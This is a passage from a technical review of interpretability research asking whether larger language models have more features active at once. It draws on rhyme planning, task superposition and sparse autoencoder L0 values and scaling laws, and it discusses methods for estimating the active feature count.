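Rhyming couplets show how a model can reactivate a feature when it is needed instead of keeping it active throughout. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the required rhyme at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features that signal the line is about to end made the model attend back to that position, which reactivated the rhyme features. The model mostly didn't need the rhyme features at the tokens in between.

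In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained two linear classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word in three model families. One used the activation vector at the newline between the two lines, and the other used the vector at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the newline classifier's lead in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it had a clear lead only in the largest models. Information about the rhyme therefore became easier to read from the newline token as models grew.

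Most of the models did not use the rhyme information at the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline's vector with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. These results don't settle whether the newline had an extra feature. A feature that nothing uses still interferes with the others, so it counts toward k. But a classifier can also detect a property from a combination of other features, so there may be no separate feature for the rhyme.

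The evidence on looking further ahead is also mixed. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared ordinary transformers with ones whose training gave them no incentive to prepare information for later tokens. The two differed little at the size of GPT-2, which means the ordinary models were doing little preparation, but the difference grew with scale. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, features useful for the very next token revealed more about later tokens than features learned in preparation for them. If one feature serves both purposes, looking ahead doesn't increase the number of active features. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that they planned mainly for the next few tokens in one artificial language.

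### Several tasks at once

A more direct test is to give a model several tasks at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that mixed examples of different tasks and ended with a single query. In one prompt, some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, while others gave it in English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B put 52% of its probability on one of the four correct answers and between 11% and 22% on each of the others.

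They call this task superposition, and measured how it changes with size in Qwen-1.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had 60 examples of six operations on a two-digit number: copying it, negating it, adding one, subtracting one, doubling and squaring. The score was how many of the six correct answers appeared among the model's six most likely outputs. Larger models scored higher, except that the 4-billion model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one on one mixture of examples. The 7-billion and 14-billion models also gave the six answers probabilities that more closely matched each operation's share of the examples.

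This supports the argument less than it might appear to, because the score depends on both skill at each task and the ability to do several at once. A small model may be unable to square a two-digit number even when that is the only task. Doing two tasks at once also doesn't require a large model. Xiong and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model on prompts that each contained a single task. When they later gave it a prompt that mixed two tasks evenly, it put about half its probability on each task's answer.

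Tasks also differ from features, since one task may involve many features and two tasks may share most of theirs. Xiong and colleagues observed task superposition in the model's output, and they distinguish it from the superposition of features. A model can spread its probability over several possible next words without having a separate feature for each.

They did look inside Llama-3 8B, using "task vectors", activation vectors that carry information about which task the examples call for. With an even mixture of two tasks, the vector fell about halfway between the vectors for the two tasks alone:

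$$V_{\text{mixed}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} V_2$$

This could be two features, each active at half strength. It could equally be one feature whose strength ranges from the first task at one end to the second at the other, in which case the mixture has no more active features than either task alone. Inserting such an average into the model made it give both answers, though with more irrelevant output than a mixed prompt produced. The parallel state usually ends after the first token of the answer, when the model settles on one task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

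### Several lines of reasoning at once

A model that holds several candidate reasoning steps at once would be a better case, if each candidate has its own direction. Models normally reason by writing text, which commits them to one token at a time. In continuous chain of thought, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token, and that vector could in principle carry several candidates. Papers on continuous chain of thought also use the word "superposition", but they use it for parallel candidates rather than for representing more features than dimensions.

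Zhu and Hao (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied a task where a model must find which points in a network it can reach by following arrows. They designed a transformer whose vector at each step encodes several search frontiers at once, and found that training produces this behaviour without explicit supervision. If each point has its own feature, k rises with the number of points under consideration. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training produces this behaviour. In a simplified two-layer model, a quantity that measures the strength of local search stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from committing to one path too early.

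Ordinary language models seem to behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) begins by testing Soft Thinking, a method that feeds an existing model a weighted average of token embeddings. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the internal vectors after a blended token were almost the same as those after the most likely token alone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But the model was usually close to certain of the next token. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18, about what 1.2 equally weighted tokens would give, so the test is weak evidence about what the model would do with several strong candidates. When the model was less certain, the candidates were typically prepositions or punctuation marks.

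They then tested Coconut, a method that fine-tunes a model to reason in continuous vectors, on logic puzzles that Coconut's inventors had designed to require parallel search. The models had 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the continuous steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had learned to answer directly from the question. The larger models did not rely on the continuous steps more than the smaller ones did. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a related finding that Coconut and a similar method gained nothing from training on additional valid chains of reasoning for the same problem.

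Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of parallel candidates only in small models that they trained from scratch on the task. One such two-layer model was right 94.5% of the time with its continuous steps and 13.8% without them. They think that pretraining on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. If so, a more capable language model will not necessarily hold more candidates, since better prediction often leaves fewer plausible ones.

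### Whether the gain is worth the interference

Each additional active feature adds error to the readings of the others, and training penalises that error wherever it harms predictions. A model will therefore represent another feature only if the benefit exceeds the harm. The best argument that more capable models can have more features active at once is that they are usually wider. As *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explains, the typical overlap between two feature directions in a model of width $d$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each active feature disturbs the others less in a wider model.

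*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows how this could raise k. It uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally frequent features, an average of 50 of which are present in each input. A narrow network gave some features a proper direction and left the rest almost entirely unrepresented, although all were equally important. Wider networks represented more features, until all of them were represented. A network that represents half the features has about 25 active on a typical input, and one that represents them all has 50. Further width reduces interference but cannot raise k above 50, because the average input contains only 50 features.

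The toy model thus supports both the argument and the objection that a text has only so many relevant facts. Which one applies to current language models depends on whether they still leave out useful features, and the toy model doesn't show whether they do. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the narrow networks left out the rarest, so each increase in width added rarer features than the last.

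*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models also need a smaller fraction of their activations to keep performing well. But a smaller fraction of a wider layer can still be a larger number of activations.

A model can become more capable without becoming wider, through more data or better post-training, and then there is no reason to expect the overlaps between its features to shrink. Guo and colleagues found that the harm from interference grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, while the harm from leaving features out grows only in proportion to that number. A model that learns to find more facts without becoming wider would therefore benefit most from combining several of them into one feature, as in the last column of the headline table.

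## Active counts in published sparse autoencoders, from small models to frontier models

Researchers usually report L0 for the sparse autoencoders they train, so an obvious first step is to look for a trend in these values across subject models.

Several of the values come from two large public collections. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) has 256 autoencoders that cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemma Scope covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the L0 and error of 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders. The values for Pythia come from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log.

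| Subject model | Width | Layer | Dictionary size | L0 | Chosen or measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 512 neurons | its only MLP | 512 to 131,072 | differs by run | measured | Bricken and colleagues |
| Pythia-70M and 410M | 512 and 1,024 | early, middle and late | 16,384 and 32,768 | 8 to 256 | chosen | *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 8 of 12 | 2,048 to about 2 million | up to 512 | chosen | Gao and colleagues |
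| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 12 of 26 | 32,768 | 10 to 2,000 | chosen | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | all 26 | 16,384 to about 1 million | about 10 to 300 | measured | Zaher and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | all 42 | 16,384 to about 1 million | several values per dictionary size | measured | Zaher and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | all 32 | 32,768 and 131,072 | about 50 | chosen | He and colleagues |
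| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | middle | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | measured | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | five-sixths of the way through | 131,072 to 16 million | 32 and 128, among others | chosen | Gao and colleagues |

"Chosen" means the trainer fixed the number of active latents in advance, and "measured" means L0 resulted from a sparsity penalty, which the trainer can still adjust.

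In a broader survey, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined every autoencoder that had a reported L0 and was listed on both Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and SAELens, a software library. Most had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low, and such values were common even for large models.

### Why these values can't show a trend

Active counts vary about as much within a single model as they do between models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with L0s from 10 to 2,000. A comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet would show active counts rising steeply with model size or falling steeply, depending on whether it used the lowest or the highest of these L0s.

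L0 also depends on the autoencoder's design, even when the language model stays the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues got an L0 of around 150 with a plain ReLU autoencoder and around 50 with a TopK one. The TopK autoencoder explained at least as much of the variance and did no more damage to the model's predictions.

One might hope to do better by applying the same sparsity penalty to every model and measuring the L0 that results. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty weight of λ = 5 after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equals the width, d. Suppose a feature has strength s and a direction perpendicular to all the others. If the autoencoder gives its latent the value z, the feature contributes

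$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

to the loss. This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, so the latent stays off unless s is greater than λ/2, or 2.5 here. In a model of width 1,024, a feature of strength 2.5 makes up about 0.6% of the average squared length. In a model of width 4,096 it makes up about 0.15%. The same penalty therefore lets through weaker features in the wider model, and L0 can rise even if the model has no more features active than before.

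A fairer comparison would find the L0 that each model needs to reach the same reconstruction error. The published figures don't allow this, partly because papers define the error differently. Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared error from always predicting the average activation vector, while He and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the activation vector. Suppose the average vector has a squared length of 3, the variation around it has an average squared length of 1, and the autoencoder's squared error is 0.4. The autoencoder then explains 60% of the variance by the first definition and 90% by the second.

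The cluster of values below 100 is no evidence against growth in k either, since it mostly reflects the settings that researchers choose.

### Larger models in the GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. Every autoencoder had K = 32 (k in their paper) and used a layer five-sixths of the way through its model. Only the subject model and the dictionary size varied.

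Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so they need even more extra latents when the target error is lower.

One would expect this if larger models have more features active at once, since 32 latents would then cover a smaller part of each activation vector. But there are at least two other explanations. Larger models might have more features in total but no more active at a time, so that a dictionary of a given size misses more of them. Or more of their activity might have no sparse structure, in which case a short list of latents could never describe it well.

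An idealised example shows why a single value of K can't distinguish these. Suppose a small model has 64 equally strong, perpendicular features active at once, and the dictionary contains all of them. With K = 32, the autoencoder captures half of them, and the error is 0.5. The table compares this with three versions of a larger model, on the assumption that latents capture none of the unstructured part.

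| Subject model | Error at K = 32 | Error at K = 128 | Error at K = 128 with a complete dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| small model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| larger model with 128 active features | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| larger model with 64 active features, of which the dictionary contains 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| larger model with 64 active features, but half of its activity unstructured | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

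At K = 32, the three larger models look the same. If the error comes from a higher active count, raising K removes it; if it comes from missing features, a larger dictionary removes it; and if it comes from unstructured activity, neither does. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to train autoencoders with many values of K and several dictionary sizes on each model in the family. Gao and colleagues varied both for GPT-4, but they compared subject models only at K = 32.

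Such a sweep would give messier results than the table. Real features differ in strength, so the error would level off gradually as K rises instead of reaching zero at a definite point. Researchers would have to measure how far the whole curve shifts towards higher K in larger models. The K needed for a given error also depends on dictionary size, because larger dictionaries can contain composite latents that each replace several simpler ones.

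K also has to stay well below the model's width, d. As K approaches d, an autoencoder can reconstruct almost anything by using the same set of directions on every token, without finding sparse features. Gao and colleagues saw this begin in GPT-2 Small (d = 768). At K = 512, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and the usual relation between K and error no longer held.

Width alone could explain part of the GPT-4 result. The best match for a random vector among a million random directions captures about 3% of the vector's squared length at a width of 768, but only about 0.6% at a width of 4,096. So even if the same share of activity were unstructured in every model, 32 latents would capture less of it in wider models.

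Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens in a text were harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, and suggest that the residual stream has more features at later positions. The comparison uses the same model, dictionary and K throughout, so the total number of features can't be the cause. But later tokens might instead use rarer features that the dictionary lacks, or have more unstructured activity. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so the result doesn't show what happens over a long document.

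### How error depends on K and dictionary size

For GPT-4 itself, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error as a function of dictionary size n and the number of active latents K:

$$L(n,K) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_K \ln K + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln K \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln K)$$

with α = −0.50, β_K = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average vector, and an error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. The formula is easier to read in this form:

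$$L(n,K) \approx 0.61\,K^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln K)} + 0.27\,K^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when K is larger. The exponent on n is 0.16 at K = 32 and 0.25 at K = 256. The second term is a floor that a larger dictionary can't remove.

For a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents with K = 32, the first term is 0.157 and the floor is 0.199, so the predicted error is 0.356. With K = 256, the first term is 0.080 and the floor is 0.167, so the predicted error is 0.247. The table lists the predictions for other dictionary sizes.

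| | 131,072 latents | 1 million | 16.8 million | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| K = 256 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Under this law, raising the number of active latents, K, from 32 to 256 in an autoencoder with a million latents reduces the error by 0.11. With K kept at 32, the autoencoder would need more than a billion latents to get the same reduction. That is far more than any dictionary in the fit has, so the figure only indicates how quickly the returns from adding latents diminish.

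The law can also be used to check whether a higher active count could produce the result across model sizes. Suppose that doubling the number of active features in the subject model has the same effect as halving K. This assumption is crude, but it follows the idea that the share of active features the latents can cover is what matters. Halving K from 32 to 16 lowers the exponent on n from 0.16 to 0.13 and, with a million latents, raises the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.41. Getting back to 0.36 takes about 10 million latents. Doubling the number of active features could therefore require ten times as many latents for the same error and worsen the exponent, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found in larger models.

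The other explanations also produce the pattern. A model with ten times as many features might need a dictionary ten times as large. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with K = 32 on random noise with 768 dimensions and got an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on the activations of GPT-2 Small. Mixing more unstructured noise into the activations would therefore lower the exponent.

The floor is some evidence that GPT-4 has activity of this third kind. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, since an arbitrarily large dictionary could in principle reconstruct every vector, but the formula fitted much worse without one. They suggest that the components of activations range from highly structured to something close to pure noise. Using eight times as many active latents (K) lowers the floor by only 16%, so a modest shortage of them probably doesn't explain it. A long tail of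 weak features might produce much the same floor, though. The fit is also for GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't show whether the floor is higher in larger models.

### The law at other layers

These constants come from one layer of one model. Zaher and colleagues fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had autoencoders in only two dictionary sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so they left the floor out of the main comparison.

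The exponent on n varied a lot between layers. At an L0 of 50, it was high in the first layers, fell to a low point in the middle and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the model. At that peak, it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.181 at the same relative depth. Two models could therefore differ at a single layer because their layers don't correspond, even if the models as a whole are equally hard to reconstruct.

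Zaher and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the set of activation vectors at each layer. One property of that shape is its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a vector can differ from its near neighbours. Another is its curvature. A combination of K latents lies in a flat space of at most K dimensions, so it can only approximate a curved surface, and if K is small some error may remain however large the dictionary is. In the 9B model, curvature alone predicted the exponents of left-out layers with an R² of 0.87. (An R² of 1 would be perfect prediction.)

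In real models, curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise together. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial datasets in which the two varied independently, and trained TopK autoencoders with K = 32 on each. For all but the lowest-dimensional datasets, intrinsic dimension largely determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Intrinsic dimension alone had an R² of 0.82, against 0.09 for curvature. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, with an R² of 0.51 against 0.23 for intrinsic dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed flat datasets almost perfectly.

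Curvature makes the third explanation of the GPT-4 result more plausible, because the leftover activity could be meaningful curved structure, like the circle of weekdays, rather than noise. If larger models have more of this structure, they would be harder to reconstruct at K = 32 even with no more features active.

The exponent also depends on whether the fit includes a floor. In the three layers of the 2B model with enough dictionary sizes to estimate one, the exponents were 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without it. A larger model's exponent could therefore look worse because its floor is higher. The distinction matters because a larger dictionary eventually makes up for a slow decline but does nothing about a floor.

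Intrinsic dimension may be related to the active count. If k features are active and each can vary in strength independently, nearby vectors can differ in about k ways. At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues fitted floors, estimates of intrinsic dimension ranged from about 15 to 26. These can't be taken as values of k, because estimates based on distances between neighbouring vectors tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is limited. Neighbouring vectors may also have different features active.

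The relation between shape and exponent was similar in the two Gemma models. A fit to one predicted the exponents of the other with an R² above 0.92, so model size seems to have made little difference after accounting for shape. However, this comparison covers only two sizes, and the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had less training relative to their size than the smaller ones. Fully trained autoencoders could have different exponents from the released ones.

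### Variance explained in larger models

Another way to compare models is to fix K and measure how much of the variance in each model's activations the autoencoder explains. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* did this for Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each autoencoder had a dictionary 32 times the model's width and was trained on 10 million tokens. The paper also measured how much the model's prediction loss increased when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

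In the middle layer at K = 8, the results were as follows.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 81% | 96% |
| squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| increase in prediction loss | 66% | 77% |

The sparse autoencoder explained nearly all the variance in the larger model, but that model's predictions worsened slightly more than the smaller model's. The squared error was almost four times as large in the 410M model, while the total variance was 18 times as large, so the error was a smaller fraction of the variance. The direction of the difference was the same at all six values of K from 8 to 256, although the gap in loss was small from K = 32 upwards.

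Nearly all of the variance in the larger model's middle layer lay along a single direction, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance by reconstructing that direction well, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. The model's predictions may depend more on directions with little variance. Results differed on measures that don't divide by the total variance. The typical error was 51% of the length of the activation vector in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one.

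The GPT-4 family experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length before training, so a few very long vectors could not dominate the variance. Any remaining inflation, if it worked as it did in Pythia, would have made the larger models appear easier to reconstruct, but they appeared harder to reconstruct.

The Pythia log also has figures that might directly suggest that larger models need more active latents. To limit the increase in loss to 10%, the middle layer needed a K of about 117 in the 70M model and 188 in the 410M model. In an early layer, the figures were 62 and 107. Such measurements would bear on k because they compare how many latents each model needs for the same result.

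The autoencoders had too little training. The larger model's dictionary was twice the size but was trained on the same 10 million tokens, and in the middle layer at K = 32 only half of its latents ever fired in the test, compared with 62% for the smaller model. When the author trained both autoencoders on 100 million tokens instead, about 95% of the latents fired in both and the order reversed, with the loss rising by 10% in the 70M model and 8% in the 410M model.

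The apparent need for more active latents may therefore come from the training budget. But the reversal is based on one run per model at a single value of K. At K = 8, where the original difference was largest, only the 70M model got a longer run. With 50 million tokens, its increase in loss fell from 66% to 33%. It isn't known how much the 410M model would have improved with a longer run.

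## Whether a model has a correct number of active features, and how to find it

Published L0 values cannot show whether more capable models have more features active at once, because the people training the autoencoders choose those values. That would matter less if each model had one correct L0 and researchers could find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a correct L0 exists. In their toy experiments, autoencoders learned the right features only when L0 was close to the number of active features. Most papers on sparse autoencoders instead treat L0 as a free choice between lower reconstruction error at higher values and a simpler description at lower values, and they treat any reasonably low value as equally good.

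### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

Their main toy model, described earlier, has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. The features have perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space, and random correlations make some pairs occur together more or less often than chance. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders at L0s of 5, 11 and 18 and compared the latents' directions with the true ones.

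At 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

More training would not have helped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder by hand, with the 50 true features as its latents, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error over 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose latents were wrong. Since training minimises this error, it leads away from the correct features.

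An example with two features shows why. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The autoencoder can use only one latent per input. The table compares a latent that points along A with one that points along 0.6A + 0.4B.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with the latent along A | Error with the leaning latent |
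|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The leaning latent reconstructs A alone with a small error, but it captures most of the pair, whereas the correct latent misses B completely. If both of the autoencoder's latents can move, it can reproduce every input here exactly by using one latent for A alone and another halfway between A and B. The second latent is the kind of composite that Till warned about.

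Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of features. Take a correct autoencoder and tilt the latent for feature i slightly, by an amount ε, towards feature j. On inputs where latent i fires and feature j is present but its own latent misses the cut, the squared error falls by about

$$2\,\varepsilon\, f_i f_j$$

where the f's are the features' strengths. On all other inputs the error rises at most in proportion to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. So a small tilt always pays if some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder may use.

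They tested this with five features, two of them active on average. They started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is only 10% too low. When one feature tended to occur with each of the other four, the latents for those four each picked up a positive component of it. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component, and when there was no correlation, they picked up nothing.

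The proof does not fully explain those results. It predicts a positive component whenever two features occur together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. The results differ probably because the proof leaves out the constant vector b. In a trained autoencoder, b can supply the average amount of an omitted feature. Each latent then only has to add the deviation from that average, which is positive, negative or zero depending on the correlation.

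Negative components may be the bigger problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

Starting with too high an L0 does less lasting damage than starting with too low an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

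These results undermine the usual way of comparing autoencoder designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the toy model, the hand-built correct autoencoder has the higher reconstruction error at every L0 below 11.

JumpReLU autoencoders, by contrast, kept an L0 close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights λ. If the same happened in language models, a plateau in L0 as λ varies would reveal the number of active features, but the paper shows the plateau only for the toy model.

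### Decoder similarity as a guide to L0

In a language model nobody can compare latents with the true features, but mixing should leave a trace. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

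If two latents would be perpendicular except that each has a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two random directions at Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304 have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so mixing on this scale would stand out from ordinary overlap if it affected enough latents.

In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true count of 11 active features. It was still lowest near the true count when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions, so that their true directions overlapped.

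They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many values of L0. As a separate check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a labelled property of a text from only a few latents.

| Subject model | Layer | Autoencoder | How c_dec varied with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b | 7 | BatchTopK | clear minimum, with a sharp rise below about 200 |
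| Gemma-2-2b | 5 | BatchTopK | sharp rise below about 200, long shallow region above it |
| Gemma-2-2b | 12 | BatchTopK | minimum around 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 12 | JumpReLU | minimum around 250 to 300 |

Probing worked best near the "elbow", the point just before c_dec rises sharply as L0 falls. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the correct L0 to be 200 to 250.

The agreement with probing matters because c_dec depends only on the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching encoder entry is almost never selected to fire. In its tests, latents whose directions matched their targets more closely tended to have more specific effects when removed, but the correlation was only moderate (r = 0.66).

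Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some of the curves are too flat above the elbow to identify a best L0, although these curves still rule out a very low one. They also note that the match with probing is imperfect, particularly at high L0.

There may be no single best L0. To see how cleanly the latents separated features, the researchers measured how strongly typical inputs projected onto each latent's direction. With clean latents, most projections should be close to zero. The projections were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but at 750 there was also a second group of large projections. They therefore suspected that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. A BatchTopK autoencoder cannot correct for this because it has one threshold for all latents after training. JumpReLU sets a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why its probing results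 held up better at high L0.

Tests on artificial data with known features give similar results. In *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 made latents detect more of a feature's true occurrences but also produced more false alarms, and no value of L0 did well on both. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score (which combines the two kinds of error, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

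These models' active count may be higher than 200, because the best L0 is below the active count when a dictionary is too small to hold every feature, as in the toy model with 25 latents. If Gemma's layer 12 has far more than 32,768 features, its active count could be well above 200. A larger dictionary might then have a higher elbow, unless it used its extra latents for composites.

We also cannot tell from these two models whether the count grows with capability. Both are small, their widths are similar (2,304 and 2,048), and the tests used different layers. Because the elbow can be placed only at "around 200", a fairly large difference between the models would go unnoticed.

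Extending the comparison to bigger models takes a lot of compute, since each point on the curve requires training a separate autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid this sweep by starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training until c_dec began to rise. This worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models, partly because c_dec responds to a change in L0 only after many training steps, which makes it easy to lower L0 too far.

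### Other ways to estimate the count

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to estimate the active count directly. They decomposed activations with an iterative algorithm in place of a one-pass encoder. Counting the nonzero entries gave too high a number, even on artificial data, because many entries were tiny. They got better results by dividing the training loss by the penalty weight and the largest latent value:

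$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i}{\lambda\, z_{max}}$$

with the top and bottom each averaged over the data. If the reconstruction is perfect and every active latent has the same value, this is exactly the number of active latents. Weaker latents count for less: values of 1, 1 and 0.5 give 2.5. Any reconstruction error raises the result.

On artificial vectors with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features, the measure tracked the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. The features' strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each active feature added 0.5 on average, and a value of 20 meant about 40 active features. With 2,048 features, the measure tracked the true value up to about 32.

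Deng and colleagues applied this to the token embeddings of several small models: four sizes of BERT, an early Google language model; TinyStories models, which write simple children's stories; and GPT-2 and its open counterpart, GPT-Neo. Wider embeddings had higher estimated counts, but the count grew more slowly than the width.

This result favours growth in k, but only for token embeddings, which are a very simple kind of vector. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so it can contain what a model has learned about a word but nothing the model infers from context, and most of the argument for growth is about such inference. The models also differed in width, and the dictionary size was always eight times the width, so the result does not separate the effect of capability from the effects of model width and dictionary size.

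For the four BERT models, they also looked at later layers, and set the penalty for each model so that the decomposition explained at least 98% of the variance. The estimated count was lowest in the embeddings, rose with depth and fell again in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features and that the last layers keep only the features used for the prediction. If so, the result of comparing models could depend on the layer.

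This measure is hard to use on current models mainly because it levels off. If even a 2-billion-parameter model has about 200 features active in its middle layers, that number would be far outside the range where the measure, as tested, is reliable.

Another approach is minimum description length, which selects the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Each active latent requires some bits to identify it and some to record its value. Identifying a latent in a dictionary of 32,768 takes up to 15 bits. With 8 bits for each value, 200 active latents take 4,600 bits. In a dictionary of about a million, identifying a latent takes 20 bits, so the larger dictionary is better only if it needs fewer than about 164 active latents for the same accuracy. This approach also rules out the infinitely large dictionary that Gao and colleagues described, since identifying its one active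 latent would take an enormous number of bits.

Researchers have built autoencoders on this principle, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that autoencoders can be compared this way only if their reconstruction errors are nearly the same. Since changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes the error, the method can't be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary.

Approximate feature activation (AFA) autoencoders instead set the number of latents separately for each input, using the length of the activation vector. If features have perpendicular directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives

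$$\|x\|^2 = f_1^2 + f_2^2 + \dots$$

so the autoencoder can add latents, strongest first, until their squares sum to about the squared length of x. Suppose that squared length is 100 and the latent values are 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Three latents give 98 and all five give 100, so the count depends on how close is close enough. If part of the vector has no sparse structure, the method will also add latents to account for that part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that AFA autoencoders tend to have a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and that an extra setting in the loss may affect it.

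### Whether there is a true count to find

All these methods assume that the model has a definite list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg work out what follows if it does. They postulate that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a fixed list of m, each multiplied by a positive strength. Here k is the maximum over all inputs, not the average. They also require any 2k of the directions to be linearly independent by some margin, so that no two combinations of up to k features give the same vector. They call the features on this list atomic.

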